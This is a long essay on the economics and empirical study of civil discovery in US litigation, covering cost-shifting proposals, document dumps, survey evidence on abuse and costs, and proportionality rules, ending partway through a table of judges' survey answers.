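Cooter and Rubinfeld call a discovery request misuse if it costs the two sides together more than it is expected to add to the value of the requesting party's claim, and abuse if the requesting party knows this. Suppose a request costs $500 to make and $20,000 to answer, and raises the expected value of the plaintiff's claim by $5,000. If the defendant pays for the answer, a rational plaintiff sends the request, because $5,000 is more than $500. If the plaintiff had to pay the $20,000 as well, it would not send the request. Threats to make requests purely to impose costs would also disappear, because the requesting party would bear those costs itself.

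Making the requesting party pay for everything would also distort settlements. Many plaintiffs have a lot to find out and little to hand over, so they would bear most of the cost of discovery and settle for less than their cases were worth. Cooter and Rubinfeld propose splitting the cost. The responding party pays for its own answers up to a fixed amount, called the switching point, and the requesting party pays any reasonable cost beyond that. In their example, the plaintiff's requests cost the defendant $2,000 to answer, the defendant's requests cost the plaintiff $1,000, and the switching point is $1,500. The plaintiff pays its own $1,000 plus $500 of the defendant's bill. The last column below applies their settlement formula to the three possible rules.

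| Who pays for answers | Plaintiff's cost | Defendant's cost | Effect on the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responding party | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 too high |
| The requesting party | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 too low |
| The responding party up to $1,500, then the requesting party | $1,500 | $1,500 | None |

Courts could base the switching point on average costs in similar past cases, so that neither side could move it by spending more. Cooter and Rubinfeld say that under this rule each side would bear the cost of its last request, but in their example only the plaintiff would. The plaintiff's costs are still below the switching point, so the defendant could make requests that cost the plaintiff another $500.

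In *How We Got Here*, E. Donald Elliott objects that Cooter and Rubinfeld worry too much about inflated bills. The risk is that if the requesting party pays, the responding party has a reason to hire expensive lawyers and waste time. Elliott argues that burdening an opponent with broad requests is much easier than padding a bill, and that judges are good at spotting padding because they review lawyers' bills whenever they award fees. Cooter and Rubinfeld disagree with him less than he suggests. They mention the risk only briefly, and they think that limiting the payment to reasonable costs would reduce it. They also recommend their rule partly because a judge can assess a bill more easily than the value of a request.

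More seriously, their definition of misuse counts only what the information is worth to the party that asks for it. Lahav gives the example of fatal crashes in the General Motors Cobalt, whose ignition switch could shut the car off while it was moving and disable the airbags. GM had identified the switch but did not understand why it was faulty, and an expert working for one of the plaintiffs found the reason. That finding was valuable to anyone driving a car with the same switch, but the definition would count only what it added to the plaintiff's claim. Cooter and Rubinfeld think the definition instead overstates the value of discovery to society, because much of what a party gains is money taken from its opponent, which leaves society no richer. That seems right for a contract dispute, but much less so for a defect that could kill people outside the case.

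### One document in a million

These models focus on excessive requests, but Bone's book also considers excessive answers. It discusses a rule that would make each party hand over all relevant information without being asked. According to *How We Got Here*, Bone warned that parties might then produce too much, to hide important documents among useless ones. If the rule punishes a party for leaving documents out but not for adding useless ones, sending everything is the safest choice, even for an honest party.

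The brake maker can make the one damaging email much harder to find without withholding anything, by adding other documents to the production. Suppose the bus company can pay its lawyers for 1,000 hours of reading at 100 documents an hour, or 100,000 documents in all, and the lawyers again have no idea where to look. If the production contains 50,000 documents, they are sure to find the email within 500 hours. If the brake maker adds 950,000 more, bringing the total to a million, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

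At $50 an hour, a search certain to find the email would cost up to $25,000 in the smaller production and up to $500,000 in the larger one. With enough documents, even a partial search may not be worth the money. Suppose the email would add $1 million to the settlement. With a million documents, the 1,000 hours of reading cost $50,000 and have a 10% chance of finding it, for an expected return of $100,000. With two million documents, the chance falls to 5% and the search roughly breaks even. With four million, it loses money on average. The brake maker can therefore deter the search by adding documents, even if the email could still be found.

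Search tools improve these odds by reducing the number of documents to read. If a word search cuts the million documents to 200,000 and the email is certain to be among them, the chance of finding it rises from 10% to 50%. Padding therefore works best when it looks important. Diane Cooley, a plaintiffs' lawyer on the panel with Lamberth, gave an example from Philip Morris's suit against the television network ABC. ABC's lawyer had told her that the documents Philip Morris produced included a memo stamped "Highly Confidential" about cockroaches in a bathroom. If a company puts that stamp on trivial papers, the stamp no longer helps a reader decide where to look.

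The lawyer also told Cooley that the documents came on red paper that nobody could photocopy, and that its fumes sent paralegals home sick. Cooley thought the paper also helped Philip Morris because ABC would have to ask for a plain copy of any document it wanted, which would reveal which documents it thought important. The story is secondhand, and Cooley was suing the tobacco industry at the time.

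### What the richer side can buy

A party that can pay for 10,000 hours of reading has little to fear from a million documents. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of why such parties might do better in court generally. He distinguished one-shotters, who rarely deal with the courts, from repeat players, who do so regularly and tend to have more resources. A repeat player can reuse its experts and research, build a reputation that makes its threats believable, settle cases that might set a bad precedent, and fight those that might set a good one. The cigarette companies that Susan Haines sued were thinking about every smoker who might sue them later, while she had only her own case to win.

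Galanter also argued, in a passage that Lahav quotes, that the more a legal system leaves to the parties, the more it favors those who are wealthier, more experienced and better organized. Discovery leaves nearly everything to the parties. But Galanter called his own claims speculative and said he had drawn them partly from "less than systematic gleanings". In 1999, Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* distinguished the essay's prediction, that parties with more resources will do better, from its explanation, that they are more often repeat players. One could be true without the other, because wealth and experience don't always go together. A wealthy surgeon may be facing a first lawsuit, while a small landlord without much money may file an eviction every month.

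Economists have tried to put merit and money into a single formula. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed one in which success depends on how far the defendant was truly at fault and on how much effort each side makes. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the plaintiff's chance of winning in that model as

p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

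Here F is the merit of the plaintiff's case on a scale from 0 to 1, x is the plaintiff's spending and y is the defendant's. The exponent α sets how strongly spending counts. The formula is easier to follow as odds:

p/(1 − p) = F/(1 − F) × (x/y)^α

Suppose the merits favor the plaintiff by three to one, so F is 3/4, but the defendant spends four times as much. If α is 1, the plaintiff's odds are 3 × 1/4, or three to four, which is about a 43% chance of winning. With equal spending, it would be 75%. The result depends heavily on α. If α is 1/2, the outspent plaintiff still wins 60% of the time, but if α is 2, only 16%. Hirshleifer and Osborne say justice is achieved when the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and they conclude that how close a court comes to this depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault.

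In this model, wealth alone gives neither side a reason to outspend the other. If each side chooses its best level of spending given what the other spends, the formula implies that they spend in proportion to their stakes. Two parties with equal stakes therefore spend the same amount, even if one is richer, and the plaintiff wins exactly as often as the merits warrant. The defendant spends four times as much as the plaintiff only if it has four times as much at stake. A cigarette company might well have that much more at stake, since a single verdict against it could encourage many more suits.

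This changes if the poorer side can't raise the money. Cooter and Rubinfeld think this is a small problem, because lawyers who work for a share of the winnings will advance the costs of a good case, much as a perfect market for loans would. Easterbrook thought people of modest means were rarely involved in cases with voluminous discovery. *Haines* is a counterexample to both, since the plaintiff's lawyers tried to withdraw when the costs became too much for them.

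Osório and Luppi object to the formula for a different reason, which is that enough spending makes victory almost certain. In their view, the weak parts of an argument give the opponent material to use, so a side with a poor case helps its opponent a little each time it adds to its argument. The simplest version of their own formula is

p = (a·x + (1 − b)·y) / (x + y)

where a and b are the shares of the plaintiff's and the defendant's arguments that are sound, and both are above one half. If 90% of the plaintiff's arguments are sound and 60% of the defendant's are, a plaintiff outspent four to one still wins half the time. No amount of spending by the defendant can push that chance below 40%. But the plaintiff has this protection only if it can find the unsound 40% of what the defendant said, and it may not find it if the defendant has buried it. Both formulas are also assumptions about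 how courts respond to spending. Neither tells us the actual value of α, or of a and b, in any real court.

### When opponents bring out the truth

A more hopeful line of research is about when rivals pursuing their own interests give a decision-maker everything it needs to know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study parties who can prove what they say and may keep quiet but can't lie. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what each party wants and what kinds of facts there are to learn, competition may be unnecessary, because the decision-maker can infer that a silent party has unfavorable facts to hide. Cooter and Rubinfeld give the example of a carmaker that advertises fifty miles to the gallon and a rival that doesn't mention fuel economy, which leads buyers to assume that the rival's cars do worse.

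Competition between the parties is not generally enough to produce the right decision if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But Milgrom and Roberts found that it can make up for much of what the decision-maker lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the decision-maker leans toward the wrong decision, the party that would lose by it will reveal the fact that corrects the mistake. A lawsuit over money and a zero-sum AI debate both fit this condition well.

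The result assumes that the party who stands to lose knows the correcting fact. After a document dump, the bus company has the email but doesn't know it. Inferring guilt from silence doesn't work either, because the brake maker did hand over the email, along with 999,999 other documents. So strong opposition between the parties gives each of them a reason to reveal the truth, but it doesn't cover the cost of finding it.

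### What happens in real cases

It is hard to measure whether money changes outcomes. A higher win rate for richer parties would not prove that it does, because a rich party may settle the cases it would lose or have stronger cases to begin with, as a bank usually does when it sues over an unpaid loan. Winning in court may also be the wrong thing to count. *A Classic at 25*, a reassessment of Galanter's essay, calls the essay in some ways a period piece and argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life.

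The evidence that costs affect settlements is better. Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise (2005), cited in *How We Got Here*, examined what American employers pay to defend against discrimination claims. Answering a complaint filed with the federal agency that handles such claims cost $4,000 to $10,000. Getting a court to decide the case without a trial cost at least $75,000, and a trial cost at least $125,000. They concluded that it almost always makes sense for an employer to settle for $4,000. At a 2012 conference on discovery, a General Electric executive said that avoiding discovery costs drove 90% of the company's settlement decisions. GE had an interest in stricter limits on discovery, so that figure deserves some caution.

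In these examples the richer side bears most of the cost. An employer has years of email to search and a former employee may have almost none, so the employee can impose costs much more cheaply than the employer can. In the tobacco cases the richer side had the advantage, because the companies could keep questioning witnesses for longer than the plaintiffs' lawyers could afford. Running up costs seems to favor whichever side can impose them more cheaply and bear them longer. Money helps a great deal with bearing them, but a large company also has more files to search.

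Lahav doubts that running up an opponent's costs is a problem in most cases, since discovery usually costs little compared with what is at stake, and suggests looking for the minority of cases where it is a problem. Court records don't help much in finding those cases. Randall Shepard, a former chief justice of Indiana, told Elliott that except in class actions, federal judges rarely see what discovery cost or what the parties settled for.

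## How common is discovery abuse, and what does it cost?

Researchers have mostly had to estimate how often lawyers abuse discovery by surveying lawyers, whose answers depend a good deal on the question. McKenna and Wiggins (1998), in *Empirical Research on Civil Discovery*, warn that lawyers may repeat common beliefs in their profession unless a survey asks about a specific case.

### The early studies

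By the late 1960s lawyers were complaining that their opponents overused discovery. The committee that drafts the federal rules commissioned a field study from the Columbia Project for Effective Justice, and William Glaser reported the results in 1968. Glaser sorted abuses into "pushing," such as demanding too much, and "tripping," such as evading a request or delaying the answer. Only 15% of the lawyers thought their opponents had used discovery to harass them even slightly. More than half complained of "fishing," which Glaser did not count as abuse. Tripping drew more complaints than pushing, mostly about late or evasive answers to written questions.

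Some of Glaser's other findings fit badly with the idea that litigants use discovery mainly to burden each other. Both sides spent more on making requests than on answering them. Cases also settled less often when both sides used discovery (76%) than when neither did (97%), although the bargaining models in the last section suggest that the threat of heavy discovery should push parties to settle. The difference remained after Glaser allowed for case size and complexity. McKenna and Wiggins suggest that parties who have already spent a lot may be less willing to settle.

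A decade later, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, counted the discovery requests in the files of more than 3,000 cases from six districts. About half the cases had no formal discovery, and fewer than 5% had more than ten requests. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) quotes the conclusion that abuse "does not permeate the vast majority of federal filings." But counting requests is a poor way to find document dumps, because it ignores the size of the reply. The bus company's one-sentence request for every email since 1995 would count as a single request, however many documents it produced. Court files also often leave out the requests and responses.

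Wayne Brazil's interviews with 180 Chicago litigators gave a much darker picture. In *Civil Discovery: Lawyers' Views of Its Effectiveness, Its Principal Problems and Abuses*, Brazil (1980) concluded that tactical maneuvering, evasion and harassment were major and costly in a high percentage of large lawsuits. Lawyers whose typical case was worth $1 million or more were much unhappier with discovery than those whose typical case was worth $25,000 or less. Overall, 69% of the lawyers said the courts gave them too little help with discovery disputes, and the figure rose to 93% among those with big cases.

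Brazil also asked the lawyers what their opponents had missed. Of those interviewed, 96% had settled at least one case while still holding "arguably significant" information that the other side had failed to discover. The big-case lawyers said this happened in about half of their settlements, and the small-case lawyers in about a quarter. In most surveys of discovery, a lawyer who never found a damaging email may report that discovery went well. Brazil's question avoids this problem because it asks the lawyer who knows what the other side missed.

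These figures call for caution because Brazil's interviews were a pilot study in one city, and lawyers who enjoy recalling what an opponent overlooked may overstate it. The figures also don't separate documents that the opponent had but didn't find from information that it never asked for.

### The federal surveys of 1997 and 2009

The Federal Judicial Center later ran two national surveys that asked lawyers about specific closed cases. For *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* (1997), Willging, Shapard and colleagues sent questionnaires to 2,000 lawyers, and 59% replied. They left out kinds of cases that rarely involve discovery. For *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (2009), Lee and Willging asked about cases that had ended in the last quarter of 2008, and about 47% of the lawyers replied. The table gives the lawyers' estimates for cases with some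 discovery, with the 1997 costs converted to 2008 dollars. One lawyer in twenty reported a figure above the 95th percentile.

| | 1997 survey | 2009 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's total costs, median | $13,363 | $15,000 |
| Plaintiff's total costs, 95th percentile | $267,250 | $280,000 |
| Defendant's total costs, median | $20,043 | $20,000 |
| Defendant's total costs, 95th percentile | $200,438 | $300,000 |
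| Discovery as a share of total costs, median | 50% for both | 20% for plaintiffs, 27% for defendants |
| Discovery costs as a share of the stakes, median | 3% for both | 1.6% for plaintiffs, 3.3% for defendants |

Discovery typically cost very little compared with the amount at stake, but in 2009 one in twenty plaintiffs' lawyers reported discovery costs above 25% of the stakes, and one in twenty defendants' lawyers reported costs above 30.5%. After adjusting for inflation, defendants' median total costs were the same in both surveys, while the 95th percentile rose by half. Lee and Willging caution that two surveys twelve years apart can't establish a trend.

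The fall in discovery's share of total costs is hard to explain. The 1997 figure left out cases with no discovery expense, while some lawyers in 2009 answered zero, but too few did so to account for much of the drop.

Most lawyers surveyed in 2009 thought the amount of discovery had been about right. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 36% said it had produced too little information and 7.5% said too much. About a quarter of the lawyers on each side thought discovery had cost too much for the stakes.

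The lawyers also gave little support to the idea that discovery costs drive most settlements. About half said those costs had no effect on whether their case settled, while 27% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 30% of defendants' lawyers said the costs made a settlement more likely. Among cases that did settle, those shares were 36% and 40%. The General Electric executive's 90% figure may be true of GE, but not of federal litigation in general.

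The survey also asked whether "discovery is abused in almost every case in federal court." Among lawyers who mainly represent defendants, 61% disagreed, as did 55% of those who mainly represent plaintiffs and just under half of those who represent both about equally. Between 16% and 23% of each group agreed. Disagreeing doesn't mean a lawyer thinks abuse is rare, since one who thinks that opponents abuse discovery in a third of cases would also disagree. Among the mainly plaintiffs' lawyers, 64% agreed that responding parties raise costs through delay and avoidance, as did 53% of those who represent both sides and 33% of the mainly defendants' lawyers. The lawyers who represent both sides are probably the best guide, since they have less reason to blame either side.

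Both questions were about federal practice in general, so they were likely to draw the received opinions that McKenna and Wiggins warned about. The same is true of the American Bar Association's 2009 survey of its litigation section, in which most members said litigation costs too much.

In the 1997 survey, 48% of the lawyers whose cases involved discovery reported some problem with it. Problems were most common in document production, where 44% of those who had been through it reported one. The usual complaints were that a party had responded inadequately (28%) or late (24%), while 15% said a party had requested too many documents. More than half of the lawyers blamed discovery problems on intentional delay or complication. But by the lawyers' estimates, the problems accounted for only about 9% of discovery spending and 4% of the total cost of litigation.

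The best national figures still describe cases that closed in 2008, because there is little newer data. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) put similar questions to lawyers in federal cases that had ended in late 2018. Only 91 responded, which the institute considers too few to support conclusions. Of the 53 who estimated total costs, the median was between $15,000 and $30,000, and two reported $850,000 or more. Again, about half said discovery costs had no effect on settlement. These answers resemble those from 2009, but with so few of them, even a large change could have gone unnoticed.

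### What it costs to read the documents

RAND's 2012 study *Where the Money Goes* examined expensive cases. Eight very large companies, three of them makers of drugs or medical devices, supplied cost data on 57 lawsuits and investigations in which they had produced electronic documents. The companies chose the cases themselves, and RAND warns against generalizing from them. Collecting the files typically accounted for 8% of the cost of production, processing them for 19%, and reviewing them for 73%.

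RAND saw little prospect of making people read faster. The highest speed anyone claimed for unassisted review was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In 36 seconds, a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words, or a page and a half, and understand roughly half of them. Some vendors group similar documents and advertise 200 to 500 an hour. RAND doubted that most large reviews could reach such speeds, because reviewers would have to apply one decision to dozens of documents at a time. The example in the last section, in which the bus company's lawyers read 100 documents an hour, therefore assumed a fast pace. Even at that pace, a million documents would take one person about five years of full-time work.

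Reviewers also disagree about which documents are responsive, meaning that they answer the request. RAND describes a 2011 experiment by Barnett and Godjevac in which seven teams of attorneys with similar training and the same instructions reviewed 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups by topic. One team marked 23% of the groups as responsive and another marked 54%, so the two disagreed about at least 3,700 groups. RAND attributes such disagreement to mistakes in applying the instructions, not to unclear documents or vague requests.

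This makes it harder to tell an honest production from a dump. If careful lawyers with the same instructions can differ that much, a production may include thousands of irrelevant documents, and omit relevant ones, without anyone intending it. The receiving side's reviewers are presumably no more consistent, which lowers their chance of finding the evidence they need. If a tired reviewer would recognize the damaging email only seven times in ten, the bus company's 10% chance of finding it among a million documents falls to 7%.

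In a 2010 survey, large companies reported producing an average of about 5 million pages in major cases that went to trial, while the trial exhibits came to 4,772 pages, or about one page for every thousand produced. The survey was by Lawyers for Civil Justice, the Civil Justice Reform Group and the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, which all represent business or its lawyers and wanted tighter limits on discovery.

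The other 999 pages may still have been useful, since parties also use documents to question witnesses and to judge what a case is worth. In the 2009 federal survey, nearly half of the lawyers in cases with electronic discovery said they had used the electronic documents to prepare or question a witness, and more than 40% had used them in reaching a settlement. Fewer than one in five said the documents had gone unused. No one can pick out the important pages without first looking through many others. The ratio shows how much material surrounds the evidence in a very large case, whether because one side asked for too much or the other handed over too much.

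### Two worlds of discovery

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of cases. Bryant Garth called them "two worlds" of civil discovery in a 1998 article of that name. In the ordinary world, lawyers exchange a few documents, perhaps question a witness or two, and settle. The other is a small number of high-stakes cases in which well-funded opponents fight over everything. The federal surveys mostly sampled ordinary cases, while RAND and the business groups studied the high-stakes ones. Brazil interviewed lawyers from both worlds and heard very different accounts.

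A few cases can account for much of the money. Among 100 plaintiffs who match the 2009 figures, the cheapest 50 cases would cost at most $15,000 each, or $750,000 in all, while the five most expensive would cost at least $280,000 each, or $1.4 million in all. Lawyers' time is also unevenly spread. Kakalik and colleagues found that the roughly half of general civil cases lasting more than nine months took up 80% of the hours lawyers spent on discovery.

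Danya Reda argued in *The Cost-and-Delay Narrative in Civil Justice Reform* (2012) that reformers had generalized from the expensive cases and described a system in crisis, although decades of research had found that most cases involve modest costs and little discovery. The surveys support Reda on this point. The experience of eight giant companies is not enough to justify a rule that limits discovery in every federal case.

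Defenders of reform can reply that the expensive cases matter out of proportion to their number. They include disputes over dangerous products and market manipulation, whose results affect many people besides the parties. A party also has the most to gain from burying a document in these cases. In the 1997 survey, 36% of lawyers reported problems with document production when the stakes were between $4,000 and $500,000, compared with 75% when the stakes were above $2 million.

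But large cases may have more trouble simply because a case with a hundred requests has more chances for something to go wrong than a case with five. Willging and colleagues found that the share of discovery spending wasted on problems was no higher in expensive cases than in cheap ones, which suggests that problems grow with the amount of discovery. Brazil's interviews, however, suggest that behavior is worse in large cases, since the lawyers who handled them described more deliberate maneuvering and more pressure from clients to harass opponents.

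High costs don't prove abuse either. *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging, 2010) used the 2009 survey to estimate how much each feature of a case adds to its cost when the others stay the same. Costs rose with the stakes, the length of the case, its complexity and the size of the law firm. Costs rose about 0.25% for each 1% rise in the stakes, so a case with ten times as much at stake would cost less than twice as much. A plaintiff represented by a firm of more than 500 lawyers paid over twice as much as one whose lawyer worked alone. Each dispute about electronic documents added about 10% to costs.

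The reformers and their critics are therefore mostly right about different cases. The typical federal lawsuit has no serious discovery problem. In the largest lawsuits, discovery is very expensive and often goes badly, but we can't tell from the surveys how much of that is abuse.

### How often parties dump documents, and what it costs the recipient

Researchers have done little to measure document dumps specifically. The most direct figure comes from the 1997 survey, in which 8% of lawyers whose cases involved document production said the materials were "excessive or disordered." The figure was 10% among plaintiffs' lawyers and 7% among defendants' lawyers. In 2009, among cases with a request for electronic documents, 9.4% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 4.4% of defendants' lawyers reported that the requesting party had called a production not reasonably usable.

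Neither question quite measures discovery abuse. "Excessive or disordered" covers a slightly messy box of papers as well as two hard drives of useless files, and a file can be unusable merely because it is in the wrong format. The lawyers did not say whether the other side had acted deliberately. The 8% figure also dates from before most companies kept millions of emails, so it is a weak guide to how common the problem is now.

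A successful dump may also go unreported, because the recipient may assume that the case simply involved a lot of documents, as the court did in *Murphy*. These percentages therefore probably miss some successful dumps, and they include some productions that were only careless. Still, they suggest that lawyers encounter something like a dump in a noticeable minority of cases, and complain more often of getting too little.

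Even less is known about what a large production costs the side that receives it. RAND counted only the producing side's expenses. Willging and colleagues put the median cost of document production at $1,100 per client, but that figure combines the costs of requesting and producing documents and doesn't show what the recipient paid to read them.

The closest estimate comes from Lee and Willging's 2010 analysis, in which plaintiffs who requested electronic documents but produced none had costs about 37% higher than plaintiffs in otherwise similar cases without such requests. That would add about $3,000 to a bill of $8,000. The analysis found no statistically significant difference for defendants in the same position. The 37% includes the cost of drafting and arguing about requests, as well as anything else that tends to come with electronic discovery. It is also an average over all kinds of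 productions, most of which were presumably not dumps.

The average bill also doesn't measure the harm done when the recipient gives up. Of the lawyers Brazil surveyed, 81% recalled not pursuing some information because of the expense, typically in about a fifth of their cases. In the 2009 survey, 31% of lawyers who mainly represent plaintiffs said that the cost of federal litigation had made at least one client abandon a claim. A party that runs out of money and stops reading has a smaller bill than one that reads everything, so in a survey of costs it can look like a party that had little to read.

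## Do proportionality and cost-shifting rules keep discovery in bounds?

The main federal safeguard against excessive discovery is proportionality, the rule that the burden of discovery must fit the needs and stakes of the case. Courts have had a duty to enforce it since 1983. Lawyers have complained ever since that courts don't enforce it, and the committee that drafts the federal rules has reworked the requirement three times. Courts can also make the requesting party pay for the discovery it requests, although the rules treat that as an exception.

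### The rule since 1983

The federal judge Paul Grimm, in *Are We Insane?*, traces complaints about disproportionate discovery back to a 1951 field study, which found that lawyers generally liked discovery but some thought its expense and delay were out of proportion to its value. The 1983 amendment required courts to limit discovery that cost too much or imposed too heavy a burden, judged by what the case needed, how much money was in dispute, what the parties could afford and how important the issues were. The committee wanted judges to limit discovery more aggressively because they had generally been reluctant to do so.

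In 1993 the committee added two more considerations, whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit and how much the discovery would help resolve the issues. It also moved the list into a separate paragraph, which made proportionality look less like part of the definition of what a party may ask for. In 2000, after hearing repeatedly that courts were not using the limits as intended, the committee added a sentence it called "otherwise redundant," which said that the limits applied to all discovery.

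The 2015 amendment put the list back into the definition and added the parties' relative access to information. It also deleted the phrase "reasonably calculated to lead to the discovery of admissible evidence," which some had misused to define what a party may ask for. The committee warns in its notes (*Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*) that a party can't refuse a request merely by reciting that it is disproportionate. The public sent in more than 2,000 comments before the change. These included complaints that several of the factors were ambiguous, according to Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015).

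### The six factors in one dispute

*Litigation Discovery Cannot Be Optimal but Could Be Better* (Moss, 2009) describes a 2007 Massachusetts case that is a convenient test of the factors. The Aubuchon company sued BeneFirst, which had administered its employee benefits, for breach of duty. Aubuchon asked for 34,000 claim forms and medical bills. BeneFirst had stored them as images with no index, and retrieving them could have taken 4,000 hours and cost $80,000. Aubuchon then cut its request to 3,000 claims. If time and cost fell in proportion, the smaller search would have taken about 350 hours and cost about $7,000.

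The court used an earlier version of the list of factors. In the current version, the first factor is the importance of the issues at stake, which covers public and personal values as well as money. The court rated that importance low. The second factor is the amount in controversy, which was modest. A modest amount is a good reason to refuse an $80,000 search, but a weaker reason to refuse a $7,000 one.

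The third factor, relative access to the information, favors Aubuchon, because BeneFirst had the records. The committee's notes say that the burden of discovery often falls more heavily on the party with more information, "and properly so." The fourth factor is the parties' resources. The notes say that a poor party can still receive discovery requests and that requests to a wealthy party still have limits.

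The fifth factor, the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues, was decisive because the claims were evidence of whether BeneFirst was at fault and how much it owed. The sixth factor, whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit, combines the other five. The court ordered BeneFirst to produce the records.

The rule doesn't weight the factors, so another court could have refused. In *Green Construction* (1990), a Kansas court turned down a request that would have meant examining nearly 62,400 claims, partly because nobody had indexed them. The court in *Kozlowski* had rejected much the same excuse from Sears.

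### Fixed limits

Some federal limits are fixed numbers that apply without any weighing. Each party may send another party up to 25 written questions. Each side may take up to ten depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. A party that wants more needs the other side's agreement or the court's permission.

These limits discourage harassment because harassing the other side uses up something a party needs. Without a limit, the brake maker might question a bus driver for a day mainly to make the bus company pay a lawyer to attend. With only ten depositions, doing so would mean giving up a witness who might know something useful. Nobody has to prove the brake maker's motive, which Easterbrook thought courts couldn't determine.

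The limit has this effect only if a party has at least ten witnesses worth questioning, since a party with three can still waste seven depositions. In a very large case the limit may be too low for honest purposes. The parties then have to argue about proportionality in court again, but the side that wants more depositions has to ask for them. In the tobacco cases behind *Haines*, the companies questioned witnesses for an average of more than 36 days a case. A limit of ten one-day depositions would have required them to justify most of those days.

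The federal rules set no such limit on document requests or on the size of the reply. The bus company can ask for every email about brakes in a single request, and the brake maker can answer with a million documents.

A party that withholds documents as privileged must describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim, usually in a list called a privilege log. The most recent amendments address this cost of producing documents. Adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) and in effect since that December, they require the parties to tell the court in their discovery plan when and how they will describe withheld documents. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the amendments aim to settle the method early, since a log that arrives just before the deadline can cause serious problems.

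The parties could save money by agreeing early to describe whole categories of documents instead of listing each one. But the committee rejected requests from defense lawyers to favor categories, according to the American Association for Justice (2024), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers. Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, likewise reads the change as encouraging flexible, negotiated privilege logs. Any savings therefore depend on the two sides cooperating, and the change does not help a party that has received too many documents.

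### The value of documents nobody has read

Moss argues that courts can't apply proportionality well, however carefully the committee words the rule. To decide whether a search is worth its cost, a court has to know both the cost and the value of what the search would find. The cost is usually easier to estimate, because the responding party can work out the hours and dollars. The value depends on three things the court doesn't know: the size of the case, the probability p that the plaintiff would win at trial, and how far the documents would change that probability.

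Even the amount at stake in a case can be hard to estimate. A plaintiff may have a strong claim for a small loss and a weak claim for large punitive damages, or may want an order stopping an illegal practice, which has no obvious dollar value. It is harder to estimate how much the documents would affect the outcome, because the court has to rule on the discovery request before anyone has read them. It can only assume they will be about as helpful as documents of that kind usually are.

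The probability of winning matters because evidence is worth most in a close case. One more document is unlikely to rescue a hopeless claim or sink an overwhelming one. Moss expresses this in a simple model, in which the court chooses the amount of discovery Q that minimizes the total cost

C = aQ + (b/Q)(p − p²)

The first term is the cost of discovery, at a dollars per unit. The second is the expected cost of a wrong verdict. It falls as discovery increases, with b setting how much the evidence matters, and it is largest when p is one half. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount of discovery:

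Q* = √(b(p − p²)/a)

p − p² is 0.25 for an evenly balanced case and 0.09 for a case with a 10% chance of success. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.3, so the weaker case should get 60% as much discovery as the even one. The exact percentage means little because it depends on the form of an equation that Moss calls relatively informal. But under any similar model, a court would allow more discovery in close cases.

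Courts traditionally refuse to consider the merits when they rule on discovery, which is the opposite of what the model recommends. Moss thinks this is wrong in principle but doubts that courts could do much better. Every plaintiff will say its case is strong, since even those with weak cases can easily say so, and the court can't check without the evidence the parties are arguing about. The bus company's request, for example, looks the same to a court whether or not the damaging email exists. So courts give similar cases similar discovery, whatever their merits, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. Weak cases get too much discovery and close ones too little, and the two errors don't cancel out.

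Moss proposes that courts postpone the most expensive disputed requests until after summary judgment, the stage at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence to justify a trial. The judge has to study the evidence at that stage anyway, and a case that survives it is more likely to be closely contested. In the meantime, the responding party would preserve the data without searching it.

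A plaintiff could lose at summary judgment because its best evidence was in the postponed documents. Moss acknowledges this risk but replies that courts already refuse many such requests outright, so a second chance would be an improvement. The bus company might not get that second chance, because if the damaging email is its only proof of what the brake maker knew, it can't survive summary judgment without it.

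### Samples, stages and closer management

A court can learn about a large set of unread documents by having someone read a sample. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case in New York, the plaintiff wanted emails stored on 94 backup tapes. UBS first produced the emails from five tapes. They were relevant, which gave the court better grounds for deciding about the rest.

Moss points out that sampling helps only if the sample is much cheaper than the full search and is likely to contain the kind of evidence the party wants. If one in every hundred of the brake maker's emails discussed the fault, a random sample of 500 would contain about five such emails. But if there is only one damaging email, and it is equally likely to be on any of 94 tapes, a sample of five tapes has about a 5% chance of including it, so the court would learn almost nothing if the sample turned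 up no damaging email.

Staged discovery improves on a random sample by starting where the evidence is most likely to be. The bus company might begin with the email of the brake maker's test engineers, and go further only if the first results justify it. This works well when the requesting party knows where to start, but the brake maker knows its own files much better and has no reason to tell the bus company where to look.

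Others think the problem is that judges don't use the powers they have. Grimm (2011), in *The State of Discovery Practice in Civil Cases*, argued that the existing rules already contained every tool needed, and that judges and lawyers should change their behavior before anyone changed the rules again. In the American Bar Association's 2009 survey, 81% of defense lawyers and 63% of plaintiffs' lawyers said that judges do not limit discovery on their own initiative. In the same survey, 67% of defense lawyers but only 38% of plaintiffs' lawyers said that judges fail to enforce the limits even when a party asks. Defense lawyers ask for limits more often, so they have more refusals to report.

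In June and July 2015, Grimm surveyed judges at training workshops. The 42 district judges came from courts in five mid-Atlantic and southern states, and the 68 magistrate judges came from across the country. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal cases, including many discovery disputes.

| | District judges | Magistrate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Get involved only when a dispute leads to a motion | 82% | 61% |
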